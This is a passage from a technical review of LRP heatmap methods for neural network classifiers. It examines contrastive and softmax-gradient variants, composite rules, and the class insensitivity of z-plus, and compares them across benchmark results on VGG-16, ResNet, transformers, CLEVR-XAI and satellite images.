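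Rounding can still distort or erase the map. In single precision, p_t near 1 can be off by about 3 × 10⁻⁸, and computing 1 − p_t by subtraction leaves this error in the result. At a probability of 0.99999, the error is 0.3% of the target's start value, so the shared map could reappear at 0.3% of its strength, which is large compared with the differences between VGG-16's class maps. If the rivals' total probability falls below 3 × 10⁻⁸, p_t rounds to 1, the target's start value becomes zero, and clipping leaves a blank map. Adding up the rivals' probabilities instead of subtracting p_t from 1 avoids both problems.

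Eriksson and colleagues suggest that weighted contrast hardly changes Grad-CAM maps when one class dominates because the maps of the improbable classes tend to cancel each other out, and because the dominant class's explanation is about three to four times as strong as the others. Neither reason applies to z-plus. Its maps have no negative scores, so they can't cancel, and conservation gives them all the same total, apart from losses to biases. The subtraction therefore remains just as strong when the network is certain. If the other classes are all about equally improbable, their weights become equal and the method turns into contrastive LRP.

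Explaining an improbable class has the opposite effect. The third class in the example has a probability of 0.1, so the start values are −0.07 for the predicted class, −0.02 for the second and 0.09 for the target. The predicted class accounts for 78% of the subtraction. If the target's probability were 0.001 and the predicted class had 0.95, the share would be 95%. The map then mainly shows where the evidence favours the improbable class over the predicted one. Since the scores sum to zero before clipping, some pixels will be positive even if the class is not in the picture, and rescaling makes them bright.

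Iwana and colleagues show that the method does badly both when the target object fills the whole image and when it is an insignificant part of the image, as in a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce". They attribute the poor results to other classes overwhelming the target, and report the same problem for contrastive LRP. The positive and negative parts of the start vector are equal in size, so the other classes cannot outweigh the target in total. They can still outweigh it on the object itself, in which case the positive scores must lie elsewhere.

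### The tests on VGG-16

Iwana and colleagues compared their method, softmax-gradient LRP, with plain LRP, contrastive LRP and Guided Grad-CAM on VGG-16, using maps for 50,000 ImageNet images. In their examples, softmax-gradient LRP removed competing objects especially well. The map for "spider web" left out almost all of the spider, and the map for "banjo" left out the guitars and a chair. Examples from ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 looked similar, but on Inception v3 all the LRP methods gave very sparse maps.

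They measured performance in three ways:

- **Covering the peak for the correct class.** In this patch test, taken from Gu and colleagues, softmax-gradient LRP lowered the class's probability more than the other two LRP methods did at every patch size from 1 to 9 pixels. Guided Grad-CAM did slightly better from 5 pixels upward.
- **Covering the peak for the second most probable class.** Softmax-gradient LRP beat all the other methods, including contrastive LRP, at every patch size.
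- **A pointing game.** They kept a chosen share of each map's positive pixels, brightest first, and counted how many fell inside the object's bounding box. Softmax-gradient LRP was the most accurate of the LRP methods. Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate when they kept fewer than 67% of the pixels, and less accurate above that.

The test with the second most probable class is the most informative about class discrimination, but it also suits the method unusually well. This is because the quickest way to lower the second class's probability is to remove something that favours it over the first class, and the start vector for the second class mainly contrasts it with the first. A good result shows that the peak is in the right place, but the patch covers at most 9 × 9 pixels, so the test provides little information about the rest of the map.

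### Later comparisons

Gur, Ali and Wolf (2020), in *Visualization of Supervised and Self-Supervised Neural Networks via Attribution Guided Factorization*, compared the three LRP methods while testing a method of their own. They removed pixels from ImageNet validation images, least relevant first, and tracked VGG-19's accuracy. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, where higher is better:

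| Class explained | Plain LRP | Contrastive LRP | Softmax-gradient LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 26.8 | 29.8 | 29.9 |
| Correct class | 26.8 | 31.6 | 32.4 |

Plain LRP scored the same in both rows, as expected of a class-insensitive method. Subtraction raised the score by 3.0 and 4.8 points, and the softmax weights added only 0.1 and 0.8. This breakdown is approximate because Gur and colleagues weight the rival classes in contrastive LRP by their logits instead of equally.

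They also used the maps to separate objects from their background. On ImageNet, softmax-gradient LRP classified 54.5% of pixels correctly, against 53.3% for contrastive LRP. On PASCAL VOC, softmax-gradient LRP again classified slightly more pixels correctly (73.1% against 72.8%), but its mean average precision was lower (32.6 against 37.9). The PASCAL VOC network could assign several labels to one picture. Such networks usually compute each label's probability separately, without a softmax, so the derivation of the start vector doesn't fit them well.

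*Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* (Qiu, Jin and Zhang, 2023) reports much worse results for the softmax weights. The experiments used VGG-16 with batch normalization, and all the LRP methods used the same rules, with z-plus everywhere except at the pixels. The first three measures in the table come from 2,000 ImageNet images and the last from 500 images with a single marked object. The last column is the paper's own method, FG-Grad-CAM.

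| Measure | Plain LRP | Contrastive LRP | Softmax-gradient LRP | FG-Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in probability after blurring the less relevant pixels (lower is better) | 25.5% | 30.6% | 40.6% | 16.8% |
| Area under the probability curve, most relevant pixels restored first (higher is better) | 0.553 | 0.567 | 0.517 | 0.608 |
| Area under the probability curve, most relevant pixels blurred first (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.192 | 0.223 | 0.087 |
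| Share of relevance inside the object's box (higher is better) | 0.484 | 0.595 | 0.521 | 0.495 |

The first row is unfair to the contrastive methods. Qiu and colleagues kept half of the pixels in each image, or only those with positive scores if there were fewer. Plain LRP gives no negative scores under these propagation rules, but a map that sums to zero may have many, so the contrastive methods could be left with fewer pixels. The second and third rows don't have this problem, and softmax-gradient LRP is still the worst of the four in both.

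Qiu and colleagues explain that both contrastive methods remove too much relevance. Pixels that support both the target and other classes lose their relevance, and softmax-gradient LRP sometimes marks the whole target object as negative. Its weights make this likely when a photograph shows one main object. For a picture of a bird, the most probable other classes are usually also birds, which depend on many of the same pixels. Subtracting their maps leaves the features that distinguish this bird from similar birds, but the network needs much more of the bird to recognize it. Iwana and colleagues had cited the many similar classes in ImageNet, including about 60 kinds of bird, as a reason to prefer their weights, but they judged this from example maps.

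The two sets of results are compatible. Covering a small patch tests the most distinctive point, while blurring or restoring the whole image tests the full ranking of pixels. Softmax weights can improve the choice of that point while making the full ranking worse.

### What the choice of rivals can add

Apart from an overall factor, the softmax-weighted map before clipping is the equal-penalty map plus a correction:

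h_t − Σ α_n h_n = (h_t − h̄) + (h̄ − Σ α_n h_n)

where h̄ is the plain average of the rivals' maps. The choice of rivals contributes only the second bracket. This bracket is also a difference between two nearly identical z-plus maps, so it too passes through the layers that cause the collapse.

Starting from the softmax gradient can remove an elephant from another class's heatmap when penalizing all the other classes equally would leave it there. But like any subtraction, it can't restore details that the lower layers have made the same for every class.

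FG-Grad-CAM shows roughly what a change above the convolutional layers can achieve. It first applies Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer, so ordinary signed gradients carry the class information through the dense layers. It then uses z-plus from there down to the pixels. It beat both contrastive methods on the first three measures in the table, but placed less of its relevance inside the object's box. Its weights also differ from LRP's in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signs.

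## Letting negative relevance through in some layers

Contrastive maps change the relevance that enters the hidden layers but keep z-plus in those layers. The other kind of repair changes the transition matrices. A composite uses a signed rule near the output, where rank collapse would erase class information, and a positive or mostly positive rule closer to the input, where signed rules produce noise.

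### The composite for convolutional networks

Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the composite as a practice that researchers had adopted because the maps looked better, without measuring whether they were better. It usually works as follows:

- The dense layers use the z-rule or its stabilized form, the epsilon rule, which adds a small constant ε to the denominator.
- The convolutional layers use the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 or α = 2. The first of these is z-plus.
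- The input layer often uses the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, whatever their weights and activations.

The rule changes between layers because the z-rule inherits the noise of gradients in deep networks, known as gradient shattering. But 13 of VGG-16's 16 weight layers are convolutions, so a signed rule in the three dense layers covers little of the network's depth.

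If the convolutions are layers 1 to k, the map is

r_1 = (Z⁺_1 ... Z⁺_k) (Z_{k+1} ... Z_n) q

where only the first bracket is non-negative. In the second bracket the denominators cancel, as they do when the z-rule covers the whole network. The relevance arriving at the top of the convolutions is therefore each neuron's activation times the gradient of the logit there, and it can have either sign.

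Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that the composite improves class discrimination, but they show this only with example maps. Besides the tiger cat and the Bernese mountain dog, their examples include a zebra with an elephant and a pair of sunglasses with a tie. They did measure localization, as the share of a map's positive relevance that falls inside the object's box:

| Rule | PASCAL VOC, all objects | PASCAL VOC, small objects | ImageNet, all objects | ImageNet, small objects |
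|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, α = 1 | 0.539 | 0.306 | 0.690 | 0.347 |
| Composite, α = 2, flat rule at the input | 0.532 | 0.307 | 0.714 | 0.397 |
| z-plus in every layer | 0.403 | 0.163 | 0.699 | 0.306 |
| α = 2 in every layer | 0.452 | 0.205 | 0.706 | 0.332 |
| z-rule in every layer | 0.480 | 0.236 | 0.632 | 0.236 |
| Guided backprop | 0.470 | 0.212 | 0.710 | 0.312 |

The cleanest comparison is between the composite with α = 1 and applying z-plus in every layer, because the two differ only in the dense layers. On PASCAL VOC, the signed dense layers nearly double the share for small objects. On ImageNet, they raise the share for small objects but slightly lower the average over all objects. Kohlbrenner and colleagues also multiply each share by the ratio of image area to box area, so that small objects count for more. The signed dense layers raise this weighted score by 79% on PASCAL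 VOC (from 1.49 to 2.66) and by 6% on ImageNet (from 1.61 to 1.70).

Better class sensitivity should produce this pattern, because PASCAL VOC pictures often contain several labelled objects, while most ImageNet pictures have one main object. But the evidence is indirect. The PASCAL VOC network, CaffeNet, also has far fewer convolutional layers than VGG-16, so there are fewer layers in which the positive rule can undo the effect of the dense layers. The measure also ignores negative relevance, so a composite map for "cat" can improve its score by assigning negative relevance to the dog. This is a real gain in class sensitivity, but z-plus cannot achieve it.

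### On VGG-16, the class controls regions but not details

Sixt and colleagues tested the composite with α = 1 and α = 2. On VGG-16, its maps did change when they randomized the network's weights from the top down. The CSC curves trace this improvement to the dense layers, where two random relevance vectors keep pointing in different directions. The vectors begin to align once the alpha-beta rule applies. However, the same image structure remained visible in the maps, and randomization seemed only to strengthen or weaken parts of it.

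VGG-16's architecture explains both results. Its last pooling layer has a grid of 7 × 7 locations with 512 channels each, and the first dense layer has a separate weight for each of these 25,088 neurons. With signed shares, the dense layers can send positive relevance to the location of the cat and negative relevance to the location of the dog. The collapse in the convolutions is mainly local, so it preserves this difference between regions but removes the differences between channels at each location.

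For a numerical example, take two channels per location and five layers that each have the columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), with no mixing between locations:

| Class explained | Location | Relevance entering the convolutions | Relevance after five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tabby" | Cat | (1, 3) | (2.28, 1.72) |
| "Persian cat" | Cat | (3, 1) | (2.29, 1.71) |
| "Tabby" | Dog | (1, −3) | (−1.14, −0.86) |

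The two cat breeds depend on different channels, but their relevance at the cat's location adds up to the same total. After five layers, the two results are almost equal. At the dog's location the total is negative, so both scores end up negative, even though one of the channels there favoured "tabby".

One of Kohlbrenner and colleagues' variants takes this loss of detail to the limit by applying the flat rule to all the convolutional and pooling layers. The resulting maps were coarse but still distinguished the cat from the dog. All the channels at one location of a convolutional layer take input from the same patch below, so under the flat rule they have identical columns, and a single layer completes the local collapse. Any class information in these maps must therefore come from the totals at each location. A composite can thus pass a visual test with two separate animals and still be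 unable to show which features distinguish two breeds of cat.

Signed dense layers also enlarge the differences between classes before the convolutions shrink them. Suppose a logit of 10 reaches the convolutions as 50 units of positive and 40 units of negative relevance. After division by the logit, the absolute values sum to 9, so the summed absolute difference between two such classes can reach 18, compared with at most 2 under z-plus. Some differences may therefore remain visible in a composite map even if its convolutions shrink them as strongly as before. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and judging by the maps that Sixt and colleagues show, the effect on VGG-16 seems small.

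### On ResNet-50, the regions merge too

On ResNet-50, the composite did not prevent the global collapse. This network averages each of its 2,048 final channels over a 7 × 7 grid and then applies a single dense layer. Sixt and colleagues attribute the failure to the averaging layer, which sends the same gradient vector back to all 49 locations, and to the convolutions just below it, which cause considerable global collapse because their grid is small.

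The first reason needs a qualification. The gradient is the same everywhere, but the z-rule multiplies it by the activations, which differ. If w_k is the class's weight for channel k and a_kp is the activation of that channel at location p, the relevance at p adds up to

m_p = (1/49) Σ_k w_k a_kp

Class activation mapping displays these totals, and they can distinguish a cat from a dog elsewhere in the picture. So the averaging does not by itself make the map insensitive to the class. But it does prevent the dense layer from weighting a channel differently at different locations, which VGG-16's first dense layer can do.

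The convolutions then remove most of what is left. The last group has three 3 × 3 convolutions, just enough for relevance from opposite corners of the 7 × 7 grid to reach the center, and six more follow on a 14 × 14 grid. The composite repairs the dense layers, where the global collapse mainly happens on VGG-16, but on ResNet-50 the collapse happens in convolutions that still use the positive rule.

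This suggests moving the switch further down on ResNet-50, so that the last group of convolutions also uses a signed rule. That should preserve the differences between regions, though neither group tested this. It would also lengthen the signed part of the backward pass and add noise. The localization table gives some idea of the harm in the extreme case, since using the z-rule in all of VGG-16's layers scores lowest of the listed rules on ImageNet.

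### Transformers use a signed chain by default

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a vector called a token. Its attention layers replace every token by a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, with weights that come from a softmax. Between the attention layers, small dense networks process each token separately. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived propagation rules for all these operations. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, then proved that a modified version of gradient times input gives the same scores:

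| Operation | AttnLRP rule | Change to the gradient calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Epsilon rule | None, if ε is negligible |
| Activation function | Pass all relevance to the input | Treat the ratio of output to input as a constant |
| Product of two activations | Half to each factor | Halve the gradient |
| Softmax | Gradient times input | None |
| Normalization | Pass all relevance to the input | Treat the standard deviation as a constant |

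For example, the program computes half of the product z_a z_b normally and adds the other half as a constant. This leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient with respect to z_a. Multiplying that gradient by z_a gives half of the product's relevance, as the rule requires.

In AttnLRP, the linear layers keep their trained weights, including the negative ones. The backward pass is therefore not a product of non-negative matrices, and the theorem behind the collapse of z-plus does not apply. AttnLRP maps could still be insensitive to the class, since products of signed matrices can also approach rank one. Attention is a specific reason for caution because its weights are non-negative and sum to one for each token, so attention layers average over tokens in both the forward and backward passes. The signed linear layers come between these averages, but measurements are needed to determine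 whether they preserve enough of the difference between two classes.

The closest thing to a test comes from language models. Arras and colleagues explained the difference between the logits of a verb's singular and plural forms, and checked whether the maps highlighted the verb's subject. On Llama-3.2-1B, the subject was among the two most relevant tokens in 88% of sentences with AttnLRP, 37% with plain gradient times input and 24% with random scores. So a signed chain can give accurate maps when the non-linear layers have suitable rules. But the result doesn't establish sensitivity to the output, because only one logit difference was explained per sentence, and a method that highlighted the subject whatever logit it explained would score just as well.

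An older method, from Chefer, Gur and Wolf's *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), is closer to z-plus. It starts with a relevance of 1 at the explained class and passes relevance back only through positive contributions. It also propagates the class's gradient and uses it to weight the attention maps. The gradient keeps its signs, so the final map can still depend on the class even if the relevance chain collapses. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Chefer and co-workers later found that leaving out the relevance and keeping the gradient made explanations more faithful in cross-attention layers, which connect two sequences of tokens. The gradient may have supplied most of the class information, but that is an inference from a finding about faithfulness.

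### Noise brings the gamma rule back in vision transformers

AttnLRP's default setting works well for language models, but Achtibat and colleagues found that it gives noisy maps for vision transformers. For these they replaced the epsilon rule with the gamma rule in the linear layers. They measured the effect by removing parts of ImageNet pictures in order of relevance, once from the most relevant and once from the least relevant. The score is the area between the two curves of the model's output, so higher is better. The results for ViT-B-16, a standard vision transformer, were:

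| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP with the epsilon rule | 2.53 |
| CP-LRP with the gamma rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the gamma rule | 6.19 |

CP-LRP is an earlier method that treats the attention weights as constants. Changing only its rule for the linear layers more than doubled the score, while AttnLRP's special treatment of attention added just 0.13. The unmodified signed rule therefore gives a much lower score here, and Achtibat and colleagues list the choice of γ for vision transformers as an open problem.

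Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (*HiLRP*, 2026) extended the approach to transformers that reduce the image's resolution in stages, such as Swin. They use γ = 0.25 in linear and convolutional layers, and 0.05 in EfficientViT's convolutions. They describe the same trade-off, with γ = 0 giving noisy pixels and a larger γ giving cleaner maps that favour positive evidence. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan considered a much larger value, γ = 1,000, appropriate for SwinV2-Tiny. That value lets almost no negative relevance through and seems the most likely of these settings to collapse.

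The risk also depends on how a paper defines the rule. Nishankar and colleagues give extra weight to positive weights, while the gamma rule defined earlier gives it to positive contributions. In a ReLU network the two are the same, because activations can't be negative. In a transformer they can. Suppose a neuron has inputs with activations 2 and −1, both with weight 1:

| γ | Shares when γ favours positive contributions | Shares when γ favours positive weights |
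|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| 0.25 | (1.67, −0.67) | (2, −1) |
| 1,000 | (1.0005, −0.0005) | (2, −1) |

When γ favours positive weights, it multiplies both contributions by the same factor, so the negative share never shrinks. The transition matrices can therefore keep large negative entries at any γ, so the argument that a large γ reproduces z-plus fails. Signed activations are also a problem for z-plus itself. Gibaru and Nyiri found that it loses part of the output on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network whose hidden values take both signs.

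No one seems to have published CSC curves for a transformer, or a systematic comparison of AttnLRP or HiLRP maps for different classes of the same image. The main tests in this literature measure other things. Achtibat and colleagues track the model's confidence in its prediction as they remove patches. *Revisiting LRP* (2025), which adds relevance for each token's position, also reports its vision results for the predicted class. Nishankar and colleagues check conservation, the location of the relevance, and agreement with Shapley values, which average an image region's effect on the output over many combinations of the other regions. They also show that using the same blob in the middle of every image reaches top scores in the pointing game when objects are large and central.

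## Whether a class-insensitive map can be faithful

In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri reported that, on VGG-16, the z-plus rule was far better than the z-rule at finding the pixels that matter for the network's prediction. They also found that it ranked the pixels in almost the same order whether it explained the predicted class or the runner-up. It isn't obvious how a map that hardly depends on the class can explain a prediction of that class so well.

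### High scores and identical maps

The first result comes from a patch perturbation test on 200 photographs from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognized ImageNet classes. The test blurs 16 × 16 patches one after another in order of their total relevance, starting once with the most relevant and once with the least relevant. As in the AttnLRP tests, the score is the area between the two resulting curves of the network's output. A random map scores about 0.

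Gibaru and Nyiri also measured how much of the absolute relevance falls on the animal in 200 pictures of pets. To measure the correlation between classes, they took 50 more Imagenette photographs and compared how the maps for the top two classes rank the pixels by absolute relevance. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same.

| Rule | Perturbation score | Relevance on the animal | Correlation between classes |
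|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| z-plus | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| Alpha-beta, weights set by each neuron's activity | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn, positive contributions | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn, with negative contributions | 0.427 | 0.820 | 1.00 |
| Random map | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

The z-rule's low perturbation score probably has little to do with the class. Half of its relevance is negative, and the signs alternate from pixel to pixel, so the scores largely cancel within a patch and their sums rank the patches hardly better than chance. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the z-rule scored 0.216, the same as z-plus with a fallback for neurons that have no positive contributions. The large gap on VGG-16 is therefore not a general advantage of positive rules.

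The two Sinkhorn rules are new. Gibaru and Nyiri show that LRP rules solve an optimization problem from entropic transport, the study of how to move mass while staying close to a reference flow. Among all the ways of passing relevance down that conserve it, z-plus is the one whose shares at each neuron are closest to the positive contributions. Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation instead compares the amounts on every connection. Its solution gives each neuron i a positive factor φ_i and sends

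z⁺_ij φ_j / φ_i

from neuron j to neuron i. An iterative procedure adjusts the factors until every neuron passes on exactly what it receives.

For example, suppose one input contributes 1 to each of two hidden neurons, which contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. The z-plus rule uses only the top layer and sends 4 units of relevance through the first neuron. The Sinkhorn rule balances both layers and sends 10/3. The second Sinkhorn rule in the table starts from the z-plus flow and adds the negative contributions as counter-evidence. Both Sinkhorn rules are slow, taking 22 and 93 seconds per image, compared with 0.16 seconds for z-plus.

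The Sinkhorn factors depend on the output being explained, so the shares in the lower layers can differ between classes, which they can't under z-plus. The theorem about a fixed product of matrices therefore doesn't directly cover these rules, but their maps still ranked the pixels in almost the same order for both classes. In the lower layers, these rules shrink the difference between classes, while the z-rule preserves it. Gibaru and Nyiri attribute the high correlations to the class entering these rules only through the output layer, but that can't be the whole reason, because the class enters the z-rule's backward pass at the same place.

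The correlation has several weaknesses as a test of class sensitivity. It rests on 50 photographs, and the top two classes may be alike, in which case their maps should agree. Taking absolute values makes no difference for z-plus but hides sign changes under the signed rules. If a map reversed every sign between two classes, the correlation would still be 1. Absolute values also raise the z-rule's correlation, because the pixel values that multiply its gradients are the same for both classes. These weaknesses do not undermine the finding for z-plus, since the random-logit test by Sixt and colleagues gave the same result with classes drawn at random.

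### One map, two perturbation scores

The perturbation test and the correlation don't contradict each other, because the perturbation test only ever follows the predicted class. A small example shows how much this matters. A picture has three patches, showing a dog, a cat and a lawn. The "dog" score is 1 while the dog is visible and 0 once it is blurred, and the "cat" score depends on the cat in the same way. A class-insensitive rule gives the dog 0.5 of the relevance, the cat 0.4 and the lawn 0.1, whichever class it explains. The table shows the scores after blurring 0, 1, 2 and 3 patches:

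| Class tracked | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Difference of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| "Cat" | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

The same map gets the best possible result for "dog" but does no better for "cat" than a random map would on average. If the network predicts "dog", the usual test covers only the "dog" result.

Most test photographs contain no cat for the map to get wrong, which was already a limitation of the 2022 occlusion comparison. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their perturbation tests "reward the maps that cover the object". When Iwana and colleagues tracked the second most probable class instead, covering the peak of the plain LRP map raised that class's probability, as we would expect from the second row.

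### Three claims a heatmap can support

Whether a class-insensitive map is faithful depends on what someone takes it to show. There are at least three possibilities:

- **Features:** the network found something in these pixels that it responds to.
- **Support:** these pixels raised the score of this class.
- **Preference:** these pixels raised the score of this class more than that of another class.

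The claims can come apart even in a linear model. Suppose an animal has three equally active features, with the following weights:

| Feature | Weight for "dog" | Weight for "cat" | Preference for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Long snout | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Pointed ears | 0 | 2 | −2 |

All three features are present, so a features map should highlight all of them. The fur and the snout support "dog". Only the snout favours "dog" over "cat", and the ears favour "cat". The fur is as important as the snout in the support map but disappears from the preference map.

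A map that is the same for both classes can accurately show the features. It can accurately show the support for both classes only if the classes depend on the same pixels to the same extent, which they don't here. It can't show a preference for one class over the other, because the difference between the two maps is zero everywhere.

There is good evidence that positive or mostly positive rules find features. On the pet photographs, z-plus gave an animal's head about 2.5 times as much relevance per unit of area as its body, and the head scored higher in 198 of 200 pictures. The head is a plausible place for the network to find features of cats and dogs. Gibaru and Nyiri caution that such shares describe how the rule distributes relevance and are not a causal test. The map for the runner-up class would probably favour the head as well, so the result doesn't show which breed the head supports.

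*Playing the Network Backward* reports similar evidence from a pointing game on ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The gamma rule was among the leading methods on both the transformer ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 when all maps were averaged over cells of 16 × 16 pixels. Averaging makes the comparison fairer because some methods give hundreds of pixels the same top score and would otherwise get credit for a hit if any of those pixels lay on the object.

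Under z-plus, a pixel can receive relevance even if it has no effect on the logit. Suppose a pixel activates two hidden neurons equally, and their weights to the logit are 5 and −5, so its contributions cancel. If another pixel contributes 3 through a third neuron, the logit is 3, and z-plus gives the first pixel 5/8 of the relevance. The z-rule gives it 5 − 5 = 0. The features claim is still true, because the pixel does activate hidden neurons, but the pixel doesn't support the class.

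### Grids of several images

Testing support requires images in which different classes have their evidence in different places. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, use a grid pointing game from earlier work. They take four images from different classes, each of which the network classifies with at least 99% confidence, and join them into a 2 × 2 grid. For each class, they make a map and measure the share of the map's positive relevance that lies in that class's cell.

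For a rule with non-negative maps, this score averages exactly 25% if the normalized map is the same for all four classes, because the map's shares in the four cells add up to 1. Relevance spread evenly over the grid gets the same average. If each class's map differs from a shared map by moving at most 5% of the relevance, the average can't exceed 30%. A class-insensitive rule can't raise its average by locating objects well, because all four cells contain an object.

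The 2022 study didn't include LRP, but Rao, Böhle and Schiele added it in an extended version, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023). They found that LRP localized well on VGG-19 and ResNet-152 even at the pixels, where the other backpropagation methods placed positive relevance almost as often outside the correct cell as inside it. But their main version of LRP combined the signed epsilon rule in the dense layers with z-plus in nearly all the convolutions, so the result doesn't show that LRP localizes well with z-plus in every layer.

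They also replaced z-plus in the convolutions with the gamma rule. Values of γ up to 0.01 localized poorly, especially at the pixels, while larger values localized well. They think that signed shares near the output determine which regions get positive relevance, and that positive rules in the layers below preserve those signs. This agrees with the earlier analysis of local collapse. The grid test can't detect the loss of detail that comes with this collapse, because it doesn't measure whether relevance falls on the right details within a cell.

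The result for ResNet-152 seems to conflict with Sixt and colleagues' finding that a similar composite didn't prevent global collapse on ResNet-50, but the grid setup is probably an easier test. The joined image is 448 pixels wide, so the last convolutions work on 14 × 14 locations instead of 7 × 7, and relevance takes more layers to spread across them. The network also classifies each location separately and then averages the class scores, so on VGG-19 the dense layers no longer connect every part of the image to every other. Finally, as in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' localization test, a composite can score better by giving the wrong regions negative relevance.

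A stricter version of the test, called DiFull, processes the four images separately and gives each its own classification head, so the other three cells can't affect the explained score. The backpropagation methods, including LRP, passed almost perfectly. Z-plus applied in every layer would also pass, even if its map within the cell were the same for every class, because relevance can't travel along connections that don't exist.

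*How to Probe* (2025) uses the grid game to compare networks trained in different ways, and LRP is one of the explanation methods it applies. The choice of LRP rule is critical in this comparison because, under a fully class-insensitive rule, every network would score 25%, however well it had learned to separate the objects.

### Questions about one object among several

The strongest evidence for pure z-plus comes from a different kind of task. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, trained a network to answer questions about computer-generated scenes with three to ten coloured shapes. The answer to a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" depends on the material of one object, so they know where the relevance should go. They tested 39,761 simple questions like this one and 100,000 that were more complex.

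Z-plus in all hidden layers did best of the LRP versions tested. On correctly answered simple questions, it put 85% of the relevance on the right object, 11% on other objects and 4% on the background. Integrated gradients put 71% on the right object, and gradient times input put 43% there. When the network's confidence in its answer was close to 100%, the z-plus share on the right object rose to 90%.

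These percentages are somewhat inflated, because Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the three colour channels and kept the best for each method. For this measure, the best ways squared the relevance, which gives the most relevant pixels a larger share of the total. If two pixels have relevances of 0.8 and 0.2, squaring raises the first one's share from 80% to 94%. On a measure that uses only the ranking of pixels, z-plus scored 0.72, still ahead of integrated gradients at 0.53.

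So z-plus can pick out one object among many, even though it fails with a cat and a dog in one picture. The question is an input to the network, so changing it changes the activations and with them the transition matrices, whereas changing the explained class leaves both the same. The network has already selected the sphere on the forward pass, and z-plus follows the strong activations back to it. The architecture also helps, because the dense layers in the middle of the network process one pair of image locations at a time and so can't spread relevance over the whole scene.

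Arras and colleagues explain only the answer the network gave. A test of class sensitivity would also explain a different answer to the same question, such as "rubber" instead of "metal". If both maps highlighted the sphere, they would score equally well, and they might be right, since the evidence for either material is on the sphere. But they wouldn't show what made the network choose metal.

Their test of composites fits this account. Using the signed epsilon rule in the last three layers gave slightly worse or similar results. Signed layers near the output help when the output must select between objects. Here the forward pass has already made that selection, so they add little.

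In a direct reply to Sixt and colleagues, Arras and colleagues suggest that the collapse may matter mainly in very deep networks, since they saw no loss of quality in their 12-layer one. Depth is unlikely to be the explanation, because the collapse was nearly complete in the six-layer network that Sixt and colleagues tested. Finding the right object also doesn't rule out collapse, for the reasons just given.

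They also question whether class sensitivity is a fair demand. An ordinary image classifier detects the same features whatever class we ask about, and only the last layer combines them into class scores. They therefore find it unsurprising that heatmaps for different classes look alike, and call the ability to focus on the right object "a slightly overstated goal" for networks trained on single-object images. This is a good defence of the features claim but not of the support claim, because the last layer's weights are part of the network too. The occlusion experiment by Kohlbrenner and colleagues indicated that the network's scores distinguish between objects, even if most of its layers don't.

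### Satellite images with several labels

Arras and colleagues accept that class sensitivity may be a reasonable demand for networks trained to give one image several labels. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, tested such networks on three collections of satellite images, with labels such as "agricultural land" and "urban land". Their random-logit test uses SSIM to compare the maps for two different labels. Random maps score near 1, so the published scores appear to be reversed, with higher scores meaning less similar maps.

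| Method | BigEarthNet | DeepGlobe | Five Billion Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Random map | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

LRP's maps for different labels were the most alike on two collections and tied with DeepLIFT's on the third. In a test that removes the most relevant pixels and checks whether the prediction falls accordingly, LRP scored between 0.61 and 0.69, well above the random map's 0.37 to 0.44. On VGG-16, z-plus also had a respectable perturbation score and maps that changed little between classes.

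The comparison doesn't isolate positive propagation, though. Klotz and colleagues used the gamma rule in the first third of the network and signed rules in the rest, and DeepLIFT, which doesn't collapse, also scored low. Some of the similarity may be genuine, because labels on satellite images often occur together. If ships and harbours both depend on water, their maps should both show water. Pixel-level maps may also share fine texture that Grad-CAM's coarse maps don't have.

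In the pointing game by Zhang and colleagues, pure z-plus located the named object less often than its contrastive version did. This is still the best evidence on pure z-plus in scenes with several objects.

### Brain scans and the weaker claim

Sixt and colleagues thought class insensitivity might do little harm in the work on Alzheimer's disease, where a scan contains no competing object. Whether they are right depends on how a doctor or researcher uses the map.

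One use is to check that the network uses the brain region of the scan at all. *CASE* notes that medical networks have relied on text in the image or on positional cues instead of signs of disease. If a z-plus map highlights a text label in the corner of a scan, that is a good reason to investigate, whichever class the label supports. The features claim is enough for this check. A map that highlights nothing suspicious is weaker evidence, because z-plus ignores negative contributions. A marking that influenced the diagnosis only by lowering the score for "healthy" could receive no relevance at the output layer.

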